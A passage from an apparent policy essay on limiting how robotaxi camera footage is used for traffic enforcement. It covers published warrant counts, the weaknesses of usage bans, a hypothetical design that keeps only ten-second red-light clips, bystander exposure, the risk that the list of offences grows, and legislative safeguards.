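Publishing the number of requests for footage lets the public see how use is growing. Google received its first warrant for all the phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to figures cited by the Supreme Court. Publishing counts need not weaken deterrence and might strengthen it by showing drivers that the threat of being caught is real, though it could equally show them how small the threat is. An operator should also publish how many vehicles' recordings it searched, because one warrant can cover a single car or every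 car in a square mile of city.

A ban on other uses would limit police to clips of dangerous driving. It would still deter bad driving, but police would lose evidence of other crimes, including some very serious ones. Such a ban is also hard to enforce. The ACLU and others sued the sheriff of Marin County, California, in 2021 for illegally sharing plate data with immigration agencies, and the sheriff agreed to stop only in a settlement the next year. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that immigration agents have had informal access to camera networks despite state laws, and the Institute for Justice (2026) says that agencies in Virginia are not following the state's plate-reader law.

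Police can describe a sympathetic purpose for a search. Sanders reports that in May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. A ban needs outside audits and a right to sue, and a later legislature can still repeal it. Having the car delete its video is a more lasting protection because nobody can recover the video afterward.

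### A car that keeps only ten seconds

Suppose a city allows robotaxis to report only red-light violations. Each car holds a few seconds of video in temporary memory and constantly overwrites it. When the software detects a vehicle running a red light and can read its plate, the car saves the video from five seconds before the violation to five seconds after. It deletes everything else, apart from any crash data the law requires it to keep.

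The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars produced about 157,000 usable recordings of offences a week. If one in 20 shows a red-light violation and the cars save only those, they will keep about 7,850 clips a week, or 22 hours of video. A fleet that works 12 hours a day films for 84,000 hours a week, so it will delete more than 99.97% of its footage. A request for every sighting of the commuter's car would return almost nothing. Even someone who ran a red light every week would be the suspect in less than one clip a year.

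But each clip shows the offender's plate, the time and place, and perhaps the faces of the driver and passengers. If each also shows ten identifiable bystanders, the clips will include 78,500 bystanders a week, or about four million a year. In a city of a million people, the average resident will appear in a clip about every three months. Blurring everyone except the offender would remove most of that exposure.

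Deleting footage can also hurt the accused. A driver who ran a red light to let an ambulance through would want to show the ambulance coming up behind, but the robotaxi may have filmed it eight seconds earlier and then erased it. A 30-second clip would be fairer to the driver but would triple the amount of video saved and probably catch more bystanders.

The larger risk is that the list of offences grows. The car still has its cameras and plate reader, and the operator can change what the car saves with a software update. If the list expanded to every offence in the example, the number of clips would rise from 7,850 to 157,000 a week, and the average resident would appear in about three clips a fortnight. The list could grow gradually, perhaps with illegal turns added first, then speeding near schools, then phone use.

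Using the cameras for something other than driving offences would be a bigger change than any of these. To catch a red-light runner, the software has to read a plate only after an offence, but to find a stolen car, a missing child or someone with unpaid fines, it has to read every plate and compare it with a list. Anyone who could add a plate to that list could follow the car around the city. The ten-second limit wouldn't prevent this, because a single frame can show where the car was and when.

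A legislature could limit the use of footage by writing the permitted offences into law, forbidding lists of wanted plates, and setting the permission to expire, as California's speed-camera pilots do after five years. Independent engineers could check that the cars' software sticks to the permitted offences. They would have to make repeated, unannounced checks, because the operator could change the software after an inspection.
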